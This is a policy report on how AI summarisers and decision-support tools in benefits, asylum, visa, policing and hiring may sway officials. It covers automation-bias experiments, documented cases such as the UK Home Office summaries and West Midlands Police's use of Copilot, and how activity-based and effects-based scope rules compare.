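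The summaries affected people's intentions and policy support less than their attitudes. Summaries that stressed harms shifted both intentions and policy support by a little over 0.2, while those that stressed benefits had no reliable effect on either. The benefit summaries had more influence on people who knew little about the issue, which suggests that expertise gives some protection. But no such pattern appeared in attitudes after people read about harms.

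*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to a caseworker's, because participants read both the summary and the material behind it. The 278 participants judged four products for a friend. Everyone read the seller's description first. Half then read Amazon's AI summary of the customer reviews, followed by four of the reviews, and the other half read the reviews before the summary. The researchers edited the summaries to be clearly positive or clearly negative, so that some contradicted the reviews.

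The order in which people read the summary and the reviews mattered most. A summary read before the reviews shifted people's attitudes by an estimated 0.9 points on a five-point scale, and one read after them by about 0.4. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided with the reviews.

In the same estimates, a negative summary that came first shifted attitudes by about 1.5 points, and a positive one by only 0.3. Part of that gap is probably due to the seller's description, which would have already given people a good impression that a positive summary could do little to improve. Still, if caseworkers react similarly, a summary that overstates a weakness in a claim will hurt the claim more than one that overstates a strength will help it.

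Participants also misjudged what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had shifted them more, and they made the opposite mistake in about 5%. An office that asks its staff how much they depend on summaries will probably underestimate that dependence.

These experiments used deliberately slanted summaries, but summarisers can also introduce a slant by accident. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four language models summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model labelled each original and its summary as positive, negative or neutral. The label changed in 21.86% of cases on average. Nearly all of those changes were to or from neutral, and complete reversals made up at most 4% for any model. About 6% of the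 summaries drew disproportionately on the beginning of the text.

In a later study by the same group, UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. 84% of those who read a summary would have bought the product, compared with 52% of those who read the original. The researchers had picked summaries that drastically changed the framing, so the 32-point gap applies to those rare cases and not to summaries in general. Most of the models were also small or old, and current ones probably distort less, but readers' responses to a distorted summary depend much less on which model wrote it.

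Summaries can also make different cases look more alike. In *Soft Deception by Design*, a set of slides on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, Quan reports that AI summaries of hotel reviews raised the apparent sentiment by up to 0.4 for bad hotels and by 0.2 for good ones, which narrowed the difference between them. If a summariser did the same to sickness claims, the people with the strongest claims would lose most.

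### One care record, written about a man and a woman

The material closest to a benefits file is in Rickman (2025), *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*. He took social workers' real notes on 617 older people from a London local authority and used a language model to make a second version of each, changing only the person's sex. Four models then summarised both versions at six different lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. If a model treated men and women alike, each pair of summaries would match apart from words such as "he" and "she".

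Meta's Llama 3 passed on every measure, but Google's Gemma did not. Gemma mentioned physical health about 5% more often and mental health about 8% more often for men than for women. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. For one pair of identical records, Gemma wrote that the man went to hospital after a fall and received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but that the woman had "subsequent health complications".

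Gemma hardly ever invented anything. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found 18 invented mentions in about 1.6 million opportunities. The gender difference came from details that the model left out of women's summaries or made vague. Each summary alone could pass as the "neutral" kind that the European Commission's draft guidelines exempt, since it adds no information and makes no recommendation. A caseworker sees only one version, so she can't tell that a man's summary would have been different.

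Rickman did not test whether social workers would have given the women less care. He argues that understating need may reduce services, because services depend on perceived need, but that meeting the person should partly correct the first impression. The notes were under 500 words, much shorter than a full record, and both models date from 2024. Llama 3 did not show this fault, so the fault can be avoided if someone checks for it before buying, though the AI Act would not require that check for an exempt summariser.

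Other research suggests that Gemma is not unusual. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports that 15 of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias found it (93.7%). This is weak evidence of how common the problem is in summaries, because researchers tend to publish positive findings more often than negative ones, and several of the studies concerned older models or tasks such as recommendation letters.

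### Doctors with a draft in front of them

Clinicians who receive AI drafts often don't follow them. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking hospital setting sent 919 replies over sixteen weeks. They started from the AI's draft in 58% of cases and kept more than a tenth of its text in 43% of those, or about a quarter of all replies. One draft told a patient to wait until a virus had cleared, which could take up to three weeks, before sending a stool sample. The clinician sent a warmer message and advised waiting four weeks.

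That pattern is common. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts and reports that uptake was low in real pilots and that clinicians edited nearly every draft before sending it. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes that software had drafted by listening to 200 appointments. Doctors mostly changed clinical facts, such as symptoms, prescriptions and test orders, and seldom changed the style. But a study of edits can't reveal the errors that doctors missed.

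*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that assisted with referrals. To check whether specialists had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments, the researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes alone which consultations had involved it, and did little better than guessing. They also found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They reasonably call this compelling evidence against direct adoption, but it doesn't exclude smaller effects, because a specialist can reach a slightly different decision and describe it in similar words.

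Experiments in which the AI is deliberately wrong produce very different results. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct grades fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. This is a clear case of automation bias, and the fall was only about two-fifths smaller for the very experienced group. But real products are not usually wrong 30% of the time, and the radiologists saw a suggested answer rather than a summary.

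In another simulation, with 223 health professionals, good AI advice helped a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

Doctors can also trust AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the unassisted group, so the doctors must often have failed to use good advice.

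These results are consistent if the AI's influence depends on whether the professional knows the facts independently. A doctor replying to a patient has read the message and may have known the patient for years, so a bad draft stands out. The radiologists had the image, but judging it was the difficult part, and the suggestion did that for them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports more generally that people defer more to outputs that are harder to check. A caseworker who took part in the interview resembles the doctor. One who knows the claimant only through tool B's summary is in a worse position than the radiologists, because they could at least look at the image itself.

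### Which remedies helped

In the March 2026 writing experiments, the team either warned participants that the assistant would be biased or told them afterwards that it had been. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. A general disclaimer that AI can make mistakes also failed. Teaching staff to be sceptical may not work either. Xu and colleagues found that people who trust AI more are often easier to sway, but the summaries in *First Impressions* swayed shoppers who were already sceptical.

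*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that AI explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase people's trust in wrong answers. This is a problem for the US exemption for clinical software, which depends on doctors being able to review the basis of a recommendation.

In the shopping experiment, reading the source reviews overrode the effect of a misleading summary, even when people had read the summary first. But there were only four reviews, and everyone had to look at them. Linking each sentence of a summary to a page of the file would make checking easier, but the links can't lead a caseworker to a fact the summary leaves out.

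Forming a view before seeing an AI's output gives partial protection against its influence. Summaries shown after the reviews had less than half the influence of those shown before. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people first judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI with a known bias and could change their own. They switched in about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed and 0.3% of those where it agreed. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show how much answering first reduced the AI's influence.

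An office could apply this by having caseworkers read the file and record a provisional decision before they see the summary, but that would eliminate most of the tool's time savings.

The remaining option is to improve the summaries themselves. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 methods, and none fixed every problem. One method gave equal space to the beginning, middle and end of a text. For one model, this improved overall coverage but also increased the share of summaries that leaned too heavily on the beginning, from 7% to 15%.

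### Fifty wrong decisions in 10,000 files

A mostly accurate summariser can still cause harm, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a benefits agency decides 10,000 claims with tool B's help, and the summary omits a key fact in 5% of them, or 500. Caseworkers catch 60% of these omissions, which leaves 200. In a quarter of those, the missing fact would have changed the outcome, so the agency makes 50 wrong decisions.

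The share of errors that caseworkers catch is the figure an office can influence most. *For the record*, a review of speech-recognition tools that draft notes, describes a study in which human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. The paper also notes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing, so 60% is a plausible guess for the share caught by caseworkers who look at the file. Those who read only the summary will catch far fewer.

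| Invented scenario for 10,000 files | Summaries that omit a key fact | Omissions caught | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers check some of the file | 5% | 60% | 50 |
| They catch as much as the doctors did | 5% | 88% | 15 |
| They read little besides the summary | 5% | 20% | 100 |
| Clerks write the summaries instead | 8% | 60% | 80 |

The last row assumes that clerks omit more than the software does. If so, tool B would prevent 30 wrong decisions, and an office that rejected it because of the other 50 would leave claimants worse off. Nobody can tell which row describes a given office without measuring how often its summaries omit something and how often its staff notice.

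Wrong decisions may also affect some groups more than others. If half the claimants are women and the tool omits a key fact in 6% of women's files and 4% of men's, there are still 50 wrong decisions, but 30 concern women and 20 concern men.

Fifty errors in 10,000 decisions are very hard to detect. A manager who carefully rechecked 100 decisions at random would have about a 60% chance of finding none of them. If the agency normally refuses 20% of claims and all fifty errors are wrongful refusals, the refusal rate rises to 20.5%. A trial comparing refusal rates with and without the tool would need about 100,000 files in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. If some of the errors were wrongful awards, they would offset some of the wrongful refusals and the rate would change even less. A trial of a few hundred or a few thousand cases could therefore find "no significant difference"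 even if the tool caused many wrong decisions.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

Officials differ from the participants in most of these experiments in ways that could make them either more or less prone to automation bias. They are trained, know the legal criteria, and have seen hundreds of similar claims. The radiologists' results suggest that such experience weakens the bias without removing it.

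Officials also work to quotas, whereas most participants could take as long as they liked. The fastest writers in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment followed the assistant most, which suggests that time pressure makes drafts more influential. But those writers chose to hurry, and may have cared least about the topic. None of the experiments on summaries described here gave one group a tighter deadline than another.

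A laboratory session lasts minutes, and Dratsch and colleagues used just ten correct suggestions to build trust. A caseworker may use the same tool for years. She may learn that it garbles dates and check them every time, or she may see 400 good summaries in a row and stop opening the files.

Participants in these studies mostly gave ratings on a scale, whereas a caseworker either grants or refuses a claim. A small shift in her opinion changes the outcome only when the claim is borderline, so the measured shifts in attitude can't be converted into a number of wrong decisions.

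No one in the shopping or writing experiments faced an appeal, and an official who expects one may read more carefully. The claimant is also the person most likely to notice that the summary left out her bad days, but this only helps if the decision letter shows what the caseworker relied on and she has the energy to challenge it. Appeals don't correct wrongful awards, because the people who receive them have no reason to appeal.

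An agency could answer much of this itself by giving pairs of caseworkers the same borderline file, each with a different but accurate summary, and counting how often they disagree. Giving other pairs identical summaries would show how often caseworkers disagree anyway. Because every file would be borderline, the agency would need far fewer than 100,000.

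## Documented cases and how organisations classify their own systems

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, already uses a tool much like tool B, which it first tested with its own caseworkers. In that trial and three other cases, officials relied on software that the rules treat as an aid. Each time, something went wrong or caused suspicion, but nobody has proved that the software changed a decision.

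### Asylum interview summaries in the UK

The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns the transcript of an asylum interview, which can exceed 50 pages, into a short summary for the official deciding the claim. A companion tool answers officials' questions about conditions in the applicant's country. Both run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants the Home Office to stop using the tools.

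The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a 2024 trial in which up to 60 officials used the summaries and 15 worked without them. Officials with a summary reviewed the transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster, which implies about 49 minutes per transcript instead of 72. They therefore spent less time reading the source itself, although some of the time saved may have been rereading by people who already knew the case.

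Specialists read every summary before officials saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office then checked a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion met its quality standard with and without the tool. Because officials never saw the removed summaries, the check could not show how those summaries would have affected decisions.

The other findings rest on small numbers. The 23% of users who were "not fully confident" in the summaries were about six of 26 survey respondents. None of the officials interviewed thought the summaries had influenced them, but the shoppers in *First Impressions* often misjudged what had swayed them. The evaluators acknowledged that the trial was small and relied on self-reporting, and recommended a full evaluation after launch.

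The Home Office gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Open Rights Group, using freedom-of-information replies and ministers' answers to MPs, found that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that the error rate was higher than in the trial. The writer and academic Sam Illingworth reports that 45 of the 203 summaries checked failed, or 22%. If the sample was random, the true failure rate is probably between 17% and 28%. If those 203 summaries are the 0.3%, the tool wrote about 68,000 summaries in four months, and about 15,000 would have failed at the same rate.

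Both conditions are uncertain because the department has not published the sampling results or the form its reviewers used, as Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. The reviewers may therefore have used a stricter definition of "fail" than the trial did, and they may have picked cases that looked doubtful.

Flawed summaries now also reach caseworkers, unless one of the rare checks catches them. According to Alsherif and Deen's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), the Home Office does not require caseworkers to compare a summary with the transcript. Applicants can correct the interview record but never see the summary, so the people best placed to spot a mistake cannot do so.

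The department argues that the tool is harmless because a human decides. Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament that officials cannot use it to decide a claim and that it is "an aid to case working" (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a written answer). Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) objects that both tools write new text for the official to consider, whereas an index would only point to existing text. It concludes that the department's use of the tools is probably unlawful, partly because applicants cannot correct inaccurate summaries of their own personal data. The campaign group commissioned the opinion, which is only a legal argument until a court accepts it.

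The British government also keeps a public register of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. Neither asylum tool is on it. Outsiders cannot tell from the register whether the Home Office decided that a summary has no significant influence, claimed an exemption, or did not file an entry.

### Canada's Chinook spreadsheet

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the department that issues visas, has used a tool called Chinook since 2018. Chinook lays out information from visa applications in a spreadsheet, so that an officer can see many applicants on one screen and complete administrative steps in batches. Officers receive their workload this way, according to Meurrens's *Chinook*, a lawyer's account of an affidavit that IRCC filed in court. IRCC measured an efficiency gain of 18% to 30%, according to its *Chinook Development and Implementation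 in Decision-Making* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee.

The public learned how Chinook works mainly through such court documents. When the news site The Logic asked why IRCC had not told applicants about the tool, the department did not answer directly and referred it to the court file. The department also said that Chinook is not a decision-making tool, although one of its parts is called the decision-maker module.

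Canada's directive covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of officials. Chinook seems to fit that wording, because an officer who reads a row of selected facts is getting help with the file. IRCC has three possible replies. It stresses that Chinook uses no artificial intelligence, but the directive also covers other technologies. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022) adds that the tool contains no decision-making algorithms. This is a better reply, because the Government of Canada (2024) guide to the directive describes its scope as the full or partial automation of an administrative decision, and arranging facts in columns may automate nothing. The guide also limits the directive to systems developed or procured after April 2020, which may exclude Chinook because of its age, however much it influences decisions.

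After MPs on the immigration committee called for more oversight, IRCC began an Algorithmic Impact Assessment of Chinook. The directive requires these assessments for covered systems, but a department can also do one voluntarily without conceding that its system is covered.

Applicants have had little success in court. In *Haghshenas v Canada*, a man argued that IRCC had relied on AI, through Chinook, to refuse his work permit. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* explains that the judge rejected this argument because the evidence showed that a visa officer had made the decision. The court had to assess whether the decision was reasonable, and a refusal can look reasonable even if the officer overlooked a letter that the spreadsheet did not display.

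An applicant who suspects this has no easy way to prove it. The Logic asked IRCC why officers could not save some of Chinook's files. In *Ocran*, a 2022 test case, the Federal Court dismissed the claim without ruling on whether the records IRCC supplied in Chinook cases were complete. IRCC maintains that everything in Chinook is also in its main database, but that database can show only which information an officer could have opened, not whether the officer saw it.

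IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, a note for ministers, states that no automated system may refuse an application or recommend refusal, and that officers may not use generative AI to support decisions on applications. Canadian visa officers therefore could not use the Home Office's summariser, which British caseworkers can use on every claim.

### A football match that never took place

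In October 2025 the body that advises Birmingham's council on safety at sports grounds recommended that no fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had supplied the evidence, much of it about violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam a year earlier. In a written report for the advisory group's meeting on 24 October, the force said Maccabi's most recent British fixture was against West Ham in November 2023, a match that never took place. Someone in the force told Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, that the fixture came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant.

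The group decided on the ban on 16 October, eight days before it received the report, so the match the software invented cannot have caused that decision. The invented match may have influenced the meeting on 24 October, when the group's chair promised to consider the question afresh.

However, AI material may have reached the group earlier. MPs investigating the affair found that a police letter of 10 October already contained questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search (Home Affairs Committee, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*, 2026). One claim was that people had been "thrown into the river". According to *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), Dutch police said the one person thrown into a canal was a Maccabi supporter. The committee did not identify which of the letter's claims came from Copilot.

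Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's errors when they briefed the group orally on 16 October, though he assumed that senior officers had them in mind. He attributed the force's advice to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. On his account, Copilot added support for a view that officers were already forming, so the group might well have banned the fans without it. The police also had real intelligence that some people in Birmingham were threatening to arm themselves.

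In August 2026 the IOPC, which investigates police misconduct in England and Wales, described the briefing of 24 October as having "underpinned" the ban. That fits Cooke's dates only if the IOPC meant the later confirmation. It is investigating four police officers, including the former chief constable, and a staff member over allegations that they took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has yet to decide whether anyone has a case to answer.

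No rule on scope applied because the force's leaders believed it had no such tool. The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff did not at first tell senior officers. In December the chief constable told MPs that the match came from "social media scraping". In January he told them that the force did not use AI, and he corrected himself by letter six days later. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it. The errors came to light because the ban drew scrutiny. The Home Secretary ordered an inspection on 31 October, MPs asked the force for its evidence on 4 November, and later that month *The Sunday Times* reported that the Dutch police did not recognise parts of the force's account.

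An inventory based on what managers know will miss this kind of use. This case is probably not the only one, since the IOPC is also investigating a Derbyshire detective who allegedly used Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases (TechSpot, *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions*, 2026).

### Police reports that software drafts

In June 2026, police in England and Wales paused the use of AI in court statements over doubts about its accuracy, according to International Business Times UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026). American police forces have adopted the practice more openly. Since 2024, the company Axon has sold Draft One, which turns audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. The officer edits and signs the report, and prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges then rely on it, often without watching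 the footage.

In the best-known error, software that police in Heber City, Utah, were testing wrote in a report that an officer had turned into a frog, because a Disney film had been playing in the background. An officer would notice that mistake, but a plausible one, such as "the driver admitted drinking", is more dangerous because the officer may half remember it and leave it in.

Utah and California responded with disclosure laws. Since 2025, Utah has required that a police report carry a notice if generative AI helped write it, and that the author certify its accuracy. A California law in force since January 2026 also requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage it drew on.

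Both laws apply to the document, so a police department can't avoid them by calling the drafting software administrative or by pointing out that an officer signed. The laws apply without proof that the draft influenced a charge or a verdict. The California rule also preserves the evidence a researcher would need to determine whether it did. Neither the Home Office nor IRCC has made comparable evidence about its own systems public.

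| Case | Proved | Suspected | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK asylum summaries | Reviewers failed 45 of the 203 they checked | Officials refused valid claims because of flawed summaries | New decisions on those 45 claims, from the transcripts |
| Chinook | Officers worked 18% to 30% faster | Officers missed evidence that the spreadsheet left out | Logs of the documents that officers opened |
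| West Midlands Police | False material from Copilot reached the advisory group | It made the group more willing to ban the fans, or to keep the ban | Evidence from members about what they relied on |
| AI-drafted police reports | Some drafts contained errors | Errors that officers missed affected charges or trials | A comparison of first drafts, final reports and footage |

### New York's hiring law

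Outsiders, including journalists, campaigners, MPs and people suing a government department, exposed most of these problems. The organisations' own classifications did little to help, which raises the question of how reliable such classifications are. New York City has the longest record of self-classification, because its hiring law leaves employers to judge whether it covers them.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* took full effect in July 2023. It covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about hiring or promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software each year for differences between racial groups and between men and women. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that they use the software.

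The city's rules limit "substantially assist" to three situations: the employer relies only on the software's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence, including human judgement. A firm that weights a software score at 40%, an interview at 30% and a written test at 30% therefore needs an audit. If it changes those weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, it doesn't, though the software will still affect who gets the job. The law doesn't cover tools that only summarise CVs without scoring or sorting the candidates.

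Few employers have published audits or candidate notices under New York City's AI audit law. Two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black could find public results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*, a trade-press article). For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

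Wright and colleagues described the result for the other 373 employers as *null compliance*, meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. An employer may use no such software, or may use it in a way the rules don't cover, and it does not have to explain why an audit is missing.

The count of 18 audits is weak evidence of compliance unless we know how many of the 391 employers needed one, as two examples with invented shares show. If half of the employers use hiring software, and a tenth of those use it in a way the law covers, about 20 need an audit, and 18 audits would mean that nearly all of them complied. If four-fifths use such software and three-fifths of those are covered, about 188 need an audit, and 18 audits would mean that nine in ten broke the law.

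The published audits are not a representative sample either. Nearly all reported ratios above 0.8, meaning that the group with the lower selection rate was selected more than four-fifths as often as the group with the highest. American discrimination cases use this threshold as a rule of thumb. Either most hiring software meets it easily, or employers with bad results kept them private, perhaps after a lawyer reconsidered whether the law covered the tool.

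The city's regulator, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, was badly placed to find out. It received two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising, since candidates who get no notice don't know that software scored them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article by an IT vendor.

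If two teams of public officials can review the same companies against the same law and one finds 1 problem while the other finds 17, some of the variation in what employers report must also come from confusion or from how hard they looked. The Comptroller's staff counted possible violations, which a court might not uphold. The department has since promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

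In a 2026 follow-up to an earlier audit, the state Comptroller found that New York City still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, that it relied on agencies to report them, and that some risk assessments were voluntary (Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026)). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. The number could have risen because agencies used more tools or because they reported them more honestly, and the city can't tell which without a complete inventory. A new office that will assess the tools and handle complaints was due in June.

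### Federal inventories in the United States

US federal agencies must mark which uses in their published AI inventories are "high-impact" under the "principal basis" test. In the 2024 inventory, agencies classed 227 of 1,757 uses (13%) as "rights-impacting or safety-impacting", the equivalent category at the time. The Office of Management and Budget changed the definition in April 2025, so a different share in later inventories would not show whether agencies had become more or less candid.

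On the 2025 inventory form, an agency can mark a use as high-impact, not high-impact, or presumed high-impact but determined not to be. The third category is the closest thing in American government to the EU's register of exempt systems, because it shows where an agency considered a listed purpose and decided that its own tool did not count. An auditor could start with those entries. But an agency that never recognised a tool as serving a listed purpose would mark it "not high-impact", and that mistake would be hard to find among thousands of harmless entries.

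Off-the-shelf products are even harder to trace. Agencies only have to certify that they use common commercial software, so if an official asked an ordinary office AI assistant for evidence, as someone in West Midlands Police did, that use might not get its own entry.

The GAO, Congress's audit office, examined an earlier round of inventories in December 2023. Twenty of the 23 agencies it looked at had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but the inventories of 15 agencies contained incomplete or inaccurate data. Two inventories listed uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. An agency gains nothing by reporting too much, so these errors suggest carelessness or confusion, and the same agencies probably also left out some AI uses by honest mistake.

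### The appliedAI exercise

In early 2023 appliedAI, a Munich organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, worked with partners to classify 106 business uses of AI under the draft EU AI Act. They rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as lower-risk, and could not clearly classify the remaining 40%. One use looked as if it might be prohibited.

On these figures, the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The European Commission assumed 5% to 15% when it proposed the law. The sample was a selection of business uses rather than a random draw from the market, so the two ranges don't quite measure the same thing.

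Because the assessors were not deciding what any vendor would have to pay, their 40% is the closest available measure of honest uncertainty. It is probably too high for today, since lawmakers later added the exemption for preparatory and procedural tasks and the Commission has since drafted worked examples. However, the exemption also adds a question that is hard to answer for any tool that summarises, and harder still for systems that act on their own. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after its release, but an AI agent may sort mail in the morning and assess claims in the afternoon.

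If careful assessors can't agree where a tool belongs, a vendor that picks the more lightly regulated category has not clearly made a mistake. It also hasn't gamed the rules unless it designed the tool to be hard to classify.

### Telling gaming from confusion

A low count of regulated systems therefore has at least four possible explanations: organisations don't use such tools, they use them in ways the law deliberately excludes, they misread the law, or they arranged things to stay outside it. Each calls for a different response, but the records above don't show which explanations apply because they contain only the organisations' conclusions. For example, an employer that decided it was outside New York's law left no public record of how it decided.

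The direction of classification errors can help distinguish confusion from self-interest. Suppose independent assessors examine 100 tools and disagree with the owners about 20 of them. If the owners were too strict in ten cases and too lenient in ten, confusion is the likely cause. If they were too lenient in 18, self-interest played a part, though this may have been wishful reading of the rules rather than deliberate misclassification.

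A regulator could learn more from an experiment, which would cost little beyond postage and some inspections. It could randomly divide employers into three groups. The first would receive nothing, the second a plain explanation of what the law covers, with examples, and the third the same explanation plus notice that inspectors will visit. Suppose 5% of the first group, 15% of the second and 30% of the third publish audits within a year. The 10-point difference between the first and second groups would mostly represent employers who had misunderstood the law. The 15-point difference between the second and third would mostly represent employers who understood it, or could have, and were waiting to see whether anyone would check. This split would be approximate, because some people only read a letter properly when it mentions an inspection.

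The other 70% would still include both employers that don't use such software and employers that redesigned their use of it to fall outside the rule. Purchasing records can separate the two groups, because an organisation that pays for a hiring tool is using one. Asking vendors for customer lists would work as well as visiting every employer, and would be quicker.

Redesign to avoid a rule can be detected from its timing and from clustering just below a threshold. If a vendor removed a score from its product in the months after lawmakers announced a rule, and put the same ranking into a summary, its release notes would show the change. Tax economists look for clusters of products that fall just short of a tax threshold, such as the 17.9-inch arrow. The same test would work on New York's rules if employers had to report how much weight they give each criterion. An unusual number of software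 scores weighted just below the interview would be strong evidence of gaming. Employers that consider themselves outside the law currently report nothing, so the figures needed for this test do not exist.

Finding out whether an exempt tool influences the people who use it requires records from the organisation itself, such as how often officials open the source behind a summary and how often they decide against what the summary suggests. Purchase records and release notes cannot show this. The Home Office could collect such data from its caseworkers now. It could also have officials decide a random sample of claims from the transcript, then show them the summary and count how many would change their decision.

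## Activity-based and effects-based scoping compared on the same cases

Suppose four countries each have a benefits office with the same tools, A to D, and only their scope rules differ. The four rules are:

- The *function list* covers software that a public authority uses to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits, or to grant or refuse them. The EU AI Act's list has a similar entry, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*.
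- The *list with an exemption* is the same list, minus tools that do procedural or preparatory work. This is roughly how the AI Act works.
- The *influence test* covers any software that changes the substance of decisions on claims, whatever its stated purpose.
- The *whole-office rule* covers every AI tool in an office that decides claims.

Both lists are activity-based, the influence test is effects-based, and the whole-office rule is entity-based. The entries for the two lists follow the worked examples in the European Commission's draft guidelines.

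| Tool | Function list | List with an exemption | Influence test | Whole-office rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, files letters | Unclear | Outside or exempt | Outside, unless it loses letters | Covered |
| B, summarises files | Covered | Exempt | Covered if caseworkers decide differently because of it | Covered |
| C, drafts letters after the decision | Covered if it composes the reasons, otherwise unclear | Covered if it composes the reasons, otherwise exempt | Outside | Covered |
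| D, scores claims for risk | Covered | Covered | Covered if its scores change how claims end | Covered |

The rules come closest to agreeing about tool D and disagree most about tool B.

Tool A's status under the function list is uncertain because the Commission treats software that files visa documents as doing listed work, but then exempts it. If lawmakers deleted the exemption and kept that broad reading, a mail sorter would need the same testing as a fraud-scoring tool. Courts would probably then read the list more narrowly, which might exclude both tool A and tool B.

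Tool C shows a gap in the influence test, which ignores letters that software drafts after the decision. If the letter gives a better reason for refusal than the caseworker had, the claimant may lose an appeal that she would otherwise have won.

### When the facts change

Suppose tool B starts ranking the evidence by importance. The function list and the whole-office rule still cover it. Under the list with an exemption, it becomes fully regulated because, under the Commission's draft, software that scores or ranks evidence does more than a narrow procedural task. The vendor could regain the exemption by returning to date order while giving some documents three lines and others half a line. The influence test would treat both versions alike if caseworkers reached the same decisions with each.

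Suppose the vendor of tool D renames it a "triage aid" and changes nothing else. The influence test and the whole-office rule still apply. The new name could matter under the two lists, because they depend on the intended purpose, which the vendor describes. It probably wouldn't help the vendor in the EU, where a system that profiles people can't be exempt.

A bolder vendor might have the triage aid return suspicious claims to the claimant as "incomplete". The draft would allow an exemption for software that flags incomplete forms and sends them back. The claimant would wait longer, though no one had refused her claim. An influence test that counted only grants and refusals would also miss this, so it would have to count delay as an outcome.

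Staff can also start generating tool C's letter before they decide, without the vendor's involvement. The influence test would cover the tool from then on, but under the AI Act the provider's original classification would stand until someone noticed the change.

### Certainty, gaming and proof

| | Function list | List with an exemption | Influence test | Whole-office rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
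| Can a vendor or office know in advance? | Usually | Less often, especially for summaries | Only after a trial | Yes |
| How could they game it? | Change the output to something unlisted | Reword the instructions and the brochure | Run a weak trial, or none | Move the work to another organisation |
| Which harmless tools does it catch? | Some | Few | Few, if the trial is sound | All of them |
| What must a regulator observe? | The product and its sales material | The same, plus when and how staff use it | Decisions with and without the tool | What the office does, and which tools it has |
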